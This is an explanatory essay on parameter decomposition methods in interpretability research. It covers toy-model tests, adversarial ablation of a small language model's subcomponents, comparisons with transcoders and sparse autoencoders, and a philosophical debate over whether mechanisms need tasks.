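Suppose we insert the 2×2 identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), into the middle of the five-feature model. Its output equals its input. The matrix has rank two, so a faithful decomposition has two rank-one subcomponents, and the model needs both on nearly every input that contains a feature.

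A misleading decomposition uses five subcomponents, one for each corner of the pentagon. Each reads and writes along its corner's direction. When only feature 1 is present, subcomponent 1 alone gives the right output, so just one subcomponent seems to be needed instead of two. The five subcomponents add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix, but we can bring the total to exactly the identity by adding a filler equal to −1.5 times the identity and claiming that the model never needs it.

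Here is what happens to an input x along arrow 1, depending on what we leave in besides that arrow:

| Also left in | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | x |
| The other four arrows and the filler | x |
| The other four arrows only | 2.5x |
| The filler only | −0.5x |

Removing only some of the supposedly unneeded parts exposes the fake, but removing all or none of them doesn't. With random masks, the output would typically be wrong by about half the length of x.

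The fan seems to work because the predictors select the right arrow for each input, a computation that the original network doesn't do. The any-combination requirement prevents the predictors from adding this computation, so researchers can make them as complicated as they like. By contrast, if a sparse autoencoder has a very complicated encoder, the network itself may not represent the features that the encoder finds.

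The lookup table, which has an invented component for every input, fails for the same reason as the fan. Braun and colleagues had already stated the any-combination requirement, but their minimality loss tested only one combination, removing every component outside the top k.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that this weaker test is easy to pass. They get an almost perfect score when they include it in the training loss, but they say this doesn't show that they have captured more of the network's computation, so they leave it out.

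The requirement also handles redundant subcomponents. If either of two subcomponents is enough on its own, removing just one doesn't change the output, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing both does change the output, so at least one must have an importance above 0. As *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* acknowledges, a subcomponent can therefore count as important even though removing it alone wouldn't change the output.

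### What the methods recovered

For the toy models of superposition, researchers can compare each true column of W with the subcomponent that matches it best. A direction score of 1 means the two point the same way, and a length ratio of 1 means they are equally long. The larger model stores 40 features in 10 dimensions.

| Toy model | Attribution-based: direction, length | Stochastic: direction, length |
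|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | Did not find the mechanisms | 1.000, 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | Did not find the mechanisms | 1.000, 1.031 |

The stochastic method also determined how many parts there were. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a summary by the company where the researchers now work, reports that the five-feature model's decomposition started with 20 subcomponents, of which 15 shrank to almost nothing. With the identity matrix added, the method found five subcomponents for W and two for the identity. The identity's two subcomponents have no meaning individually, since many other pairs would add up to the same matrix. But the model nearly always needs both together, so grouping them recovers the identity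 as a single mechanism.

The network with 50 neurons and 100 functions is a less straightforward test. Both methods split its input matrix, which feeds the neurons, into 100 parts, one for each function. The attribution-based method also split the output matrix, which reads from the neurons, into about 100 parts. The stochastic method instead found 50 subcomponents in that matrix that the network nearly always uses together, which amounts to a single mechanism of rank 50.

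Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the stochastic result is right and blame the other on a poor choice of k. Their decomposition more closely matches how the original network uses its neurons. But they admit they did not know beforehand which answer to expect, so for the output matrix this was not a test against a known mechanism.

Their method can also produce a result much like the attribution-based one. When they weighted the importance loss too heavily, the output matrix split into roughly one subcomponent per function. They could tell that something was wrong because the importances fell well below 1 and the reconstruction error rose. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced most of this splitting to a software detail that allowed masks to go slightly below zero. When they prevented this, the splitting largely disappeared.

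The stochastic method also found mechanisms that span layers. With 50 neurons divided between two layers, it found 100 mechanisms that each used neurons in both, plus an output mechanism of rank 50. With 51 neurons in three layers and 102 functions, which had been too difficult for the attribution-based method, it found 102 such mechanisms and an output mechanism of rank 51. But these results varied with the random starting point. The researchers grouped the subcomponents using their knowledge of what each network computes, so these experiments don't show that an algorithm could have found the groups.

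According to Bushnaq and colleagues, earlier work also used parameter decomposition to find induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated sequence) in a transformer trained on an artificial version of that task. For networks whose mechanisms are unknown, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* suggests inserting a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, and checking whether the method recovers it. This check would be useful, but a method could pass it and still fail on mechanisms that the network learned by itself.

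### Searching for the worst masks

When Bushnaq and colleagues moved from toy models to language models, they found that random masks were too weak a test. Suppose a network carries the same signal in ten subcomponents and fails only if less than a tenth of each remains. A predictor might wrongly assign all ten an importance of 0. Random masks would reveal the mistake only if all ten fell below 0.1 at once, and the chance of that is one in ten billion.

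Adversarial parameter decomposition searches for such failures deliberately. Where the stochastic method draws r at random, Bushnaq and colleagues also look for the values of r that do the most damage:

adversarial reconstruction loss = maximum over r of the average, over inputs x, of D( f(x; W), f(x; W′(r)) )

The search starts with some values of r, calculates how changing each one would affect the error, and moves each in the direction that increases the error. Any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1 is reset to the nearest endpoint. The search can only remove subcomponents with a predicted importance below 1, because a subcomponent with an importance of 1 always has a mask of 1.

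A full search at every training step would be too slow, so Bushnaq and colleagues keep the values of r from one batch of text to the next and improve them three times per step. The risk is that training could produce a decomposition that keeps the search stuck at values of r that do little damage. To evaluate a finished decomposition, they start a new search for each batch and run it for longer. They also use the same values of r for every text in the batch, because tuning the masks to each text separately may rule out decompositions that seem correct.

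They keep the stochastic loss, with equal weight, because it prevents training from stalling early and from concentrating on the worst removals at the expense of ordinary ones. But they no longer compute a separate layerwise loss, which would have required an extra run of the language model for each of its 24 weight matrices. Instead, they mask a random subset of the matrices, which can be a single matrix or all of them.

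Two other changes make the method harder to game or improve its predictions. In the stochastic method, the subcomponents add up to the original matrix only approximately. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the difference, Δ = W − sum of U_cV_cᵀ, as another component with its importance fixed at 0, which makes the total exact by definition. The random masks and the search both apply to Δ, so leaving anything the network needs in Δ now raises the loss.

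They also replace the tiny predictors with a single transformer that takes as input the activations entering all 24 matrices, because whether the network needs a subcomponent can depend on what happens elsewhere. Based on the dimensions they give, this predictor has about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times the 28 million it helps to decompose. The predictor would be hard to trust if it could take over part of the computation, so the decomposition relies heavily on the any-combination requirement.

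### Splitting subcomponents that do two jobs

Even a rank-one subcomponent can combine unrelated mechanisms. Suppose one mechanism reads the direction (1, 0), another reads (0, 1), and both write to the same output direction. Their sum reads (1, 1) and writes to that output direction, so it also has rank one. If the network never needs both mechanisms at once, the importance loss is the same whether they are separate or combined.

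Bushnaq and colleagues noticed signs of this problem in practice. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed along the read direction and the other when they pointed the opposite way. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a theoretical network that has 64 rank-one circuits in layers 21 neurons wide. Only one circuit is in use at a time, and the circuits form eight groups of eight. The circuits in each group add up to a single rank-one matrix, so the importance loss is no lower for 64 mechanisms than for eight.

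Their solution is to penalize frequent use slightly more than in proportion to its frequency. If n_c is the number of times that the network needs subcomponent c in a batch, the penalty for c is proportional to n_c × log₂(1 + n_c). For two mechanisms that the network needs 100 times each, never together, the penalty is:

- combined: 200 × log₂(201) ≈ 1,530
- separate: 2 × 100 × log₂(101) ≈ 1,332

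The penalty for keeping them separate is now smaller. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula mainly by experiment, but they also offer a reason for the logarithm. An error in a stored subcomponent does harm each time the network uses that subcomponent, so subcomponents used more often need to be stored more precisely. The number of extra bits this requires grows with the logarithm of how often they are used.

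The frequency penalty affects what counts as a mechanism. A network might detect cats along one direction and cars along another, and respond to both in the same way. Its weights are the same whether we describe them as one "cat or car" mechanism or as two. If cats and cars rarely appear together, the penalty favours two. That choice seems reasonable, but it comes from the researchers' measure of simplicity.

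The complete loss has five terms. In this table, averages are over all token positions in the batch, N is the number of weights, and n_c is the sum of g_cᵖ over the batch:

| Loss | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | D between the original output and the output with the worst masks found | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | D between the original output and the output with random masks | 0.5 |
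| Importance | average of the sum over c of g_cᵖ | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | average of the sum over c of g_cᵖ × log₂(1 + n_c) | 0.0001 |
| Leftover | (1/N) × sum of the squared entries of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The last weight is so large because the squared entries of Δ are tiny, averaging about 0.0000024 by the end of training. The exponent p starts at 2 and gradually falls to 0.4. When p is 2, an importance of 0.1 gives a penalty of only 0.01, which makes early training easier. When p is 0.4, the same importance gives a penalty of about 0.4, so the loss is closer to a count of the subcomponents the network needs at all.

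Bushnaq and colleagues usually have to tune the weight of the importance loss and two learning rates for each new network, and decomposing a large model takes a lot of computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey need less computation when they decompose a network on chosen inputs only, because they let a single high-rank component handle everything else, but they can't get a full list of the network's mechanisms this way.

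## What decomposition found in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied adversarial parameter decomposition to a language model they had trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. The model is tiny by current standards, with 67 million weights, and they decomposed 24 of its matrices, which contain about 28 million of those weights. Unlike most toy models, it learned its mechanisms from ordinary text, and nobody knew beforehand what those mechanisms were.

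The decomposition allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were used, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. The model needs about 205 of these (2.1%) for each token. That is about nine per matrix, although each matrix could have a rank as high as 768. The last layer accounts for 92 of the 205 and the second layer for only 19.

### How well the parts reproduce the model

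If the model really needs only those 205 subcomponents, it should predict text about as well without the others. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The intact model's loss is 2.71, so it typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 15. Here is how the loss changes under different masks, always without the leftover Δ:

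| What stays in the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the intact model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed subcomponents, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
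| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

"Pretraining compute recovered" compares the masked model with earlier versions of the intact one. Training took 100,000 steps, so a score of 8% means the masked model predicts text only as well as the intact model did after about 8,000 steps. Loss falls quickly early in training and then very slowly, so a rise in loss of just 0.01 lowers the score by almost 18 percentage points.

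Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other method with a published score, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. They recovered 8% to 27% after decomposing every layer of their own model, but GPT-4 is far larger, so the comparison doesn't tell us much.

The model does better with random amounts of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents than with none of them, so together they must still contribute something. The random masks preserve about half of that contribution on average.

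The adversarial search is a much harder test, and the longer it runs, the worse the result:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the ablated model typically gives a likely token a little under half the probability that the intact model gives it, and its text isn't complete nonsense. A model that guessed blindly, giving all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the ablated model does much worse than that. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents clearly matter a great deal, so the decomposition doesn't fully meet the requirement of mechanistic faithfulness. Shi and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their survey.

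Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every possible search for harmful ablations. If a network stores many circuits in superposition, the idle circuits each add a little noise to the output, and the noise mostly cancels out. A search that removed every idle circuit with negative noise and kept every one with positive noise could wreck the output, even though the network wasn't using any of them. The researchers say they don't know how much robustness to demand, and suggest asking which ablations someone might realistically perform.

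That is sensible advice for editing a model, but it probably doesn't excuse these results. The search had to use the same masks for 128 texts at once, so it could not easily exploit accidental noise in any one of them. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible.

### Comparison with transcoders

They also trained two kinds of transcoder on the same model. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP, while a cross-layer transcoder has features that can also write to later layers. They replaced all four MLPs at once, with either transcoders or the subcomponents, and measured how much the loss rose. With the same number of active pieces, the subcomponents raised the loss less than the transcoders did.

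There is no obvious way to count the pieces, because each MLP has two weight matrices and a cross-layer feature affects several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted them per module, per MLP and by the total number of weights involved. The subcomponents did better by all three measures.

But this comparison was somewhat unfair to the transcoders. The subcomponents had been trained to preserve the model's final output, whereas researchers usually train transcoders to match the output of each MLP. So they trained new transcoders to preserve the final output as well. This required another choice, because a transcoder in a later layer can read either the intact model's activations or activations that the earlier transcoders have already altered. Here is how much the loss rose for per-layer transcoders and for the subcomponents:

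| | Tested on intact activations | Tested on altered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on intact activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Subcomponents | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The subcomponents no longer have a clear lead over the transcoders, which match or beat them when the test resembles the training. The subcomponents' advantage in the first comparison therefore probably came largely from the training objective. But the transcoders fail badly when the test changes. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of computing what the MLPs compute. For someone who wants to know which parts a model uses, stability across tests seems more important than the lowest loss on one test.

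### What the subcomponents respond to

Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection to compare how interpretable the pieces are. A language model is given several texts on which a piece is active and one on which it isn't, and has to pick out the odd one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoders and better than transcoders trained on the final output, but only after Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1. They justify this cutoff by noting that it raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

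Many subcomponents have roles that are easy to describe. In the second layer's attention, one responds to "and", "or", "but" and "&". Another responds to words about position in time or space, such as "December" and "South", and a third to the titles and introductions of texts, especially scientific papers. Other subcomponents are harder to interpret. One in the first layer's MLP responds to female names and text about women, but also to other contexts that may be mostly scientific.

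A subcomponent's importance can be more informative than its activation. One attention subcomponent activates strongly on linking verbs such as "is" and "seems" wherever they occur. However, it usually matters to the model's output only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem" but not "she is excited". It works by directing attention back to the earlier word, so it has little effect when there is no suitable word to attend to, however strongly it activates.

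### Six subcomponents or 150

The model typically uses hundreds of subcomponents to process even a short prompt, so Bushnaq and colleagues looked for those behind a single prediction. In "The princess lost her crown", the intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They kept the subcomponents fixed and computed new importances for this prompt alone, setting as many as possible to zero while keeping "her" likely.

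They did this twice. The first time, they only required "her" to be likely when they removed the unneeded subcomponents outright. This is the usual way to search for a small circuit. The second time, "her" also had to stay likely under random and adversarial masks. The results were very different:

| How they chose the set | Size | Probability of "her" with the rest removed | With random masks on the rest | With adversarial masks on the rest |
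|---|---|---|---|---|
| For success only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| For robustness as well | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two short chains. The first carries the information that a princess is female to the next word, through two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP and two in the last layer's attention. The second consists of two subcomponents in the third layer's MLP, which respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

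Both chains are also among the strongest influences in the larger set, and the model does seem to use them. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed just the last subcomponent of the first chain from the intact model, the model's top prediction changed to "his". The six subcomponents also predict "her" on a prompt they weren't chosen for, with "lady" in place of "princess", although random masks on the other subcomponents then lower the probability of "her" to 0.275.

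But the six subcomponents leave out most of what affects the prediction. One sign of this is that they make "her" more likely than the intact model does. Other parts of the model make other words more likely, and the six don't counteract them. This doesn't matter when everything else is removed, but when the adversarial search restores some of the other parts, the probability of "her" falls almost to zero. Random masks don't expose the problem, and using them to choose the set doesn't solve it. That method gave a set of 14 subcomponents, for which the adversarial search also drove the probability of "her" below 0.0005.

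The prompt "The prince lost his crown" gave similar results, with six subcomponents chosen for success and 160 for robustness. Of the 150 in the robust set for the princess prompt, 95 also appear in the robust set for the prince prompt at the same positions in the sentence. The small set for "his" also contains a chain from "prince" to the pronoun, but its subcomponents respond to both male and female contexts. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only these six, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

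### Closing a bracket

The other case is the prompt "< u , v >". After "v", the intact model gives ">" a probability of 0.547, so it must retain the information that an angle bracket is open. Choosing subcomponents for success gave a set of 14 that failed completely under adversarial masks, while choosing them for robustness gave 158.

Many of the 158 involve brackets and similar symbols. Two in the later MLPs seem to pick out this type of bracket. Removing both from the intact model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.046 and shifts the model towards other closing symbols, such as ")".

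The robust set also includes five subcomponents through which the second layer's attention writes its output at "v". Bushnaq and colleagues removed these five in three different settings:

| Where they removed the five subcomponents | Probability of ">" afterwards |
|---|---|
| The intact model | 0.015 |
| The robust set, with adversarial masks on the rest | 0.021 |
| The robust set, with the rest removed outright | about 1.000 |

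The top row shows that this layer's attention is essential to closing the bracket, although the last row alone would suggest that it's irrelevant. This is better evidence against judging a circuit by success alone than the collapse of the six subcomponents, because the top row involves no adversarial search, so a harsh search can't explain why the intact model fails.

The bracket case also includes a mechanism that crosses layers. The grouping algorithm grouped one subcomponent from the second layer's attention with two from the third layer's, and the model needs all three mainly at opening angle brackets. Such examples are rare in this work. Bushnaq and colleagues seldom used the groups, because individual subcomponents were usually interpretable already, and they didn't tune the grouping carefully. Most of their findings are therefore about rank-one subcomponents rather than whole mechanisms.

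### Being enough and being used

Bushnaq and colleagues think much of the research on circuits has the same flaw, since it also keeps a small set of parts and disables the rest in one fixed way. They show the flaw in one small model on a handful of prompts, so it is still unclear how common it is elsewhere. There was an earlier hint of it in the indirect-object circuit, which scored well when Wang and colleagues disabled everything else but did badly on their most demanding completeness test. That test used a search similar to the adversarial one, but milder.

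A defender of the task-relative account can reply that the small and large sets are answers to different questions. The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", and they are the shortest route to it from "princess". That remains true even if they don't show which parts the model actually uses.

Anyone who gives this reply concedes a lot, though I would not call it an evasion. Researchers who publish a circuit usually want to say how the model performs the task, not just name some parts that could perform it. A high score with everything else removed is not enough evidence for that stronger claim, but they can keep the six if they mean only that those parts could perform the task.

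The larger set doesn't establish what the model uses either. Some of the 150 subcomponents may be unnecessary, since redundant ones can count as important. The set is also not fully robust, since adversarial masks still lower the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443. Even this search rewarded a high probability for "her" instead of a match with the intact model, which is why the 150 alone give it a probability of 1.000. Bushnaq and colleagues' method can also search for a set that matches all the model's probabilities at that position, but they didn't use it that way in these experiments.

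Bushnaq and colleagues found the 9,972 subcomponents using the training data, without specifying a task. To choose 150 of them, however, they had to specify a task, consisting of a prompt, a position in it and a word to predict. Philosophers like Craver and colleagues could say that the mechanism for predicting "her" was identified only at this step. Supporters of the data-driven account could answer that its parts had already been found. On this evidence, the two accounts can be combined, using the training data to find the parts and the task to select among them.

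### Editing the model by hand

If a subcomponent does what researchers think it does, editing it should let them change the model's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by trying to make the model complete all emoticons, such as ":)" and ";)", as surprised faces like ":o". Because a colon has many other uses, the edit had to depend on whether the model was treating the colon as the start of an emoticon.

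Six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP respond to the first character of an emoticon and to little else. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one of them by replacing its write direction with one that makes "o" more likely. They left its read direction unchanged so that it would still respond to the same characters. The edited model then predicted "o" after those characters.

They compared the edit with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. They measured how likely "o" became and how much the model's other predictions changed, both within 20 tokens of an emoticon and in text generally. After training on 10 examples, LoRA changed the other predictions near emoticons less than the manual edit, but it did worse on text in general. After training on 947 examples, it did better than the manual edit on both measures.

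Fine-tuning is therefore the better way to make this change if someone has enough examples. But in this experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues used the decomposition to find the examples, by looking for tokens on which the edited subcomponent was important. The manual edit needed no further training, and might be more useful when labelled examples are hard to get. It was also the first editing technique they tried. But they say they cherry-picked the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The experiment confirms what one subcomponent does, but doesn't show that most behaviours could be edited this way.

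### Earlier results on small transformers

The work on this model followed a smaller study from November 2025, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, which used an extended version of the stochastic method without adversarial masks. Its first test was on a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. The transformer received 64 tokens, including a marker that appeared once at a random position and again at the end. It had to output the token that followed the first marker.

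A known solution has two steps. First, the token after the first marker attends to that marker and records that the marker precedes it. Then the final marker attends to this token and copies it.

The decomposition found this procedure. In the first layer, it used one subcomponent each for the queries, keys and values, which together determine where a head attends and what it copies. In the second layer, it used one each for the queries and keys but 11 for the values, about five of them at a time. The second layer's values must identify the copied token, and it would be hard to distinguish 128 possible tokens with a single direction. Attention in the second layer was almost identical to the original network's, with a KL divergence of 0.002, but the match was less close in the first layer, where the divergence was 0.385.

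The second test used GPT-2 small and two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The decomposition needed 96 subcomponents. In the first layer's MLP, two subcomponents were specific to Bryant's name and one to Woods's. Suppressing their directions in the original model made it much less likely to predict the correct sport and had little effect on other facts. This weakened the association from athlete to sport but not from sport to athlete. When prompted for the most famous athlete in golf, the model still output "Tiger Woods".

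Most of GPT-2 small is unused on two sentences, so training the decomposition on so little data can write a new, simpler computation into the unused weights, such as a few subcomponents in the last layer that directly output "golf". The study discouraged this by replacing only a random selection of layers at a time, so that an invented mechanism couldn't rely on the rest of the decomposition. The effects of suppression in the original model suggest that the three subcomponents weren't invented. But as Vigouroux and Sharkey found with their two Python prompts, the parts that explain a couple of sentences may not be the parts that the model uses across its training data.

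### Larger models

Shi and colleagues note that parameter decomposition had been tested only on models of up to about a hundred million weights, and that no outside group had audited the adversarial method. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai moved to larger models in *Weights Read and Write Features*, also from September 2026. They decomposed one weight matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, but have not decomposed a whole model the size of Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion weights.

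The method learns a set of activation features, as a sparse autoencoder does, and pairs each one with a rank-one piece of the weight matrix. Each piece is active only when its feature is. Training makes the active pieces reproduce the output of that matrix, so it doesn't require running the rest of the model to check the effect on its predictions.

Cao and colleagues also ran the adversarial method on the same matrices. In Gemma-2-2B, its pieces scored 0.20 on intruder detection, no better than guessing, while the pieces from their own method scored 0.62. Their method's pieces also overlapped much less in the tokens on which they were active (0.03 against 0.44, where 1 means complete overlap). Cao and colleagues think the final output is too distant a signal for learning about one matrix in a deep model. Adding their local measure to the adversarial method's training improved its results,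 which supports this explanation, though it still did worse than their own method.

This is a bad result for the adversarial method, but perhaps not a decisive one, because Bushnaq and colleagues say that the method usually needs careful tuning for each new network, and they tuned it for a whole four-layer model. Cao and colleagues also got their better scores after dropping the requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination. They had found that these requirements had mixed or negative effects. They say that an ordinary transcoder is a special case of their method. Without those requirements, nothing rules out decompositions like the fan of arrows, in which the choice of active pieces performs computation that the original network doesn't.

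Cao and colleagues decomposed GPT-2 small without using any labels from the indirect-object task. They found that some of the resulting pieces detect duplicate names, some perform S-inhibition and some move names to the output. These are the main jobs that Wang and colleagues had found by testing attention heads on that task. Cao and colleagues knew which circuit they were looking for, so they didn't discover the task from the pieces. But methods that start from a task and those that start from ordinary text can evidently lead to some of the same machinery.

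## Whether the training data replaces the task or is one

Philosophers who accept Glennan's Law could look at everything that parameter decomposition has found and say that it still found mechanisms for a phenomenon. Craver and his co-authors wrote about worms, not about parameter decomposition, so we have to piece together the argument they would probably make:

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
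| Every mechanism is a mechanism for some phenomenon. | Glennan's Law |
| A relation between inputs and outputs can be a phenomenon. | Craver and colleagues |
| Parameter decomposition keeps whatever preserves a network's outputs on its training inputs. | Bushnaq and colleagues |
| Producing those outputs on those inputs is a relation between inputs and outputs. | Reconstruction |
| So parameter decomposition also finds mechanisms relative to a phenomenon, though a very broad one. | Reconstruction |

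The argument that the training data is itself a task is hard to fault. Craver and colleagues describe the worm's retreat as a relation between a tap and a backward movement, and they call the level of such input–output relations "phenomenal". A language model's next-token probabilities on a body of text also fit that description. Sharkey came close to accepting the conclusion when he told Filan that decomposing a network means decomposing what it is doing, which "depends on the input distribution".

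### A phenomenon that nobody picked

Supporters of the data-driven account can reply that a phenomenon is supposed to pick out which parts belong to a mechanism, and that such a broad one rules out almost none. This reply is also a reconstruction. Testing a bicycle on one long night ride has the same problem, because the ride needs nearly every part.

If we define the task as "producing these outputs on these inputs", we can infer only that the mechanism includes nearly the whole network. That isn't enough to show that three subcomponents in different layers belong together because the model needs them at opening angle brackets. Bushnaq and his co-authors learned that by looking at when the model used them.

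The researchers ran the model on ordinary text and found subcomponents for brackets, without having chosen bracket closing in advance. They also didn't score the model's answers as right or wrong, as they would have for a task, because the masked model has to reproduce the intact model's mistakes as faithfully as its right answers.

A philosopher could answer that once we know about the bracket subcomponents, we also know what they are for, and that Glennan's Law never required anyone to notice the phenomenon first. That is correct, and it means the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The philosophers have a good argument that nobody can define a network's mechanisms without mentioning something the network does, so the data-driven account still needs phenomena. But they have not shown that an investigator must first divide what the network does into separate behaviours, so the account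 can do without tasks.

The reply still has a weak point, because the model's developers chose its training text and the researchers who decomposed it chose to compare next-token probabilities. Neither group made these choices with brackets in mind, which protects the researchers from finding only what they were looking for. But if another reasonable collection of text would have given quite different parts, choosing the data could matter as much as choosing a task.

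### How much the parts change with the data

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tested how the choice of training text affects sparse autoencoders. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same text from different random starting points, then counted the features in one that closely matched a feature in the other. The text came either from the language model itself or from three collections of instructions and answers. These collections were unfamiliar to the Pythia models, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

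| Text used to train the autoencoders | Features shared, Pythia 1.4B | Features shared, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 71% | 29% |
| Alpaca | 71% | 22% |
| Open-Instruct | 71% | 22% |
| FLAN | 61% | 13% |

In the larger model, agreement fell by more than half on the least favourable collection. But in five other models, Cho and colleagues found that the autoencoders agreed about as well on two broad collections of web text as on the models' own text, and usually slightly better. They suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models learned. If so, a researcher may not need the exact training data, only something similarly broad.

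In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B. When they kept the model and data the same but changed the random starting point, only 30% of the features recurred. They did not test whether different datasets give the same features, but a test of that would need to account for this variation. If autoencoders trained on two different datasets also shared 30% of their features, the random starting points alone might explain the differences.

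According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations well from relatively little data, but needs much more to learn features that reliably reappear in another run. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has used enough data.

More data of the same kind can't always separate two features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that if two features always occur together, no method that learns only by reconstructing the data can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Features that occur together often, but not always, can also merge. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that an autoencoder can keep fewer features active by learning "red triangle" as a single feature instead of learning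 "red" and "triangle" separately.

### Decomposing a model on part of its data

For parameter decomposition, the most direct evidence comes from changing the data on purpose. Bushnaq and colleagues proposed decomposing a model on only a subset of its data. Vigouroux and Sharkey carried this out with two streams of text:

- **Target text**, which they want to explain. Here the model has to work with a few rank-one subcomponents, while an adversarial search removes as much of everything else as it likes.
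- **General text**, from the model's original training distribution. Here a large catch-all component, containing all the weights that the subcomponents don't account for, stays fully switched on.

Parts of the model that are never needed on the target text end up in the catch-all, so nobody has to take them apart. Including the general text discourages subcomponents that would interfere with the model's other behavior.

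One experiment used CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages, as the target text for the four-layer model that Bushnaq and his co-authors had decomposed. The CSS decomposition took about 7% of the computation of the full one and gave 1,638 subcomponents instead of 9,972. With only those subcomponents, the model still predicted CSS fairly well, with a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the intact model. On every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2, and the model tended to repeat a single word, such as "the" in English text.

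Some of the subcomponents were very specific to CSS. One mattered for indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such subcomponents damaged the model's predictions of CSS but not its predictions of other languages. Vigouroux and Sharkey couldn't simply remove all 1,638, because the model also uses many of them elsewhere.

The subcomponents changed most when the target was tiny. On the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", the full decomposition of the four-layer model uses 1,708 subcomponents. When Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted only those two prompts, they found 77. They explain that the method can add two subcomponents into one if they are always active together, and by the same amount, on the target text. Their settings may also explain some of the difference, since even at the end of training they weighted the importance loss five times as heavily as in the full decomposition.

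The five-feature toy model with a rank-two identity matrix in the middle shows the effect without this complication. When the target data contained only one feature, the method recovered only the rank-one slice of the identity matrix that carries that feature, because one feature occupies only one direction. When the target data contained three features, the method recovered the whole matrix.

These changes are at least orderly, in that most subcomponents found for the two Python prompts together match ones found for a single prompt. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the four-layer model on each prompt separately and compared the results with the 77 subcomponents for the two together. Of those 77, 69 had strong matches: 18 with subcomponents from the numpy prompt only, 19 with subcomponents from the pandas prompt only, and 32 with subcomponents from both.

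The parts found this way can also be real parts of the network. In a 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the write directions within two pairs of subcomponents, each with one for numpy and one for pandas. The edited model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in the middle of ordinary code, and most of its other predictions barely changed. They had not trained the decomposition to allow such swaps, and they tried only these two pairs.

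So a decomposition can describe a network accurately and still divide it differently from a decomposition on broader data. Vigouroux and Sharkey advise users to choose target data that separates the components of interest "at the desired granularity". Choosing this data is much like choosing a task. The user singles out CSS, for example, even though she doesn't say what the model does with it or how to score it. The philosophers' objection is therefore stronger against decomposing a model on a subset of the data than against decomposing it on all of the data.

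### Choices that remain once the data is fixed

Two researchers with the same model and the same text could still disagree about which parts the model needs. Most subcomponents affect the output to some degree, so the answer depends on how much error the researchers will accept. Bushnaq and his co-authors suggest training a predictor that gives each subcomponent a cut-off instead of a single importance. A researcher could then read the same decomposition as a short, rough description or as a longer, more accurate one. She would still have to choose between them, but she could see how much accuracy she gained for the added length.

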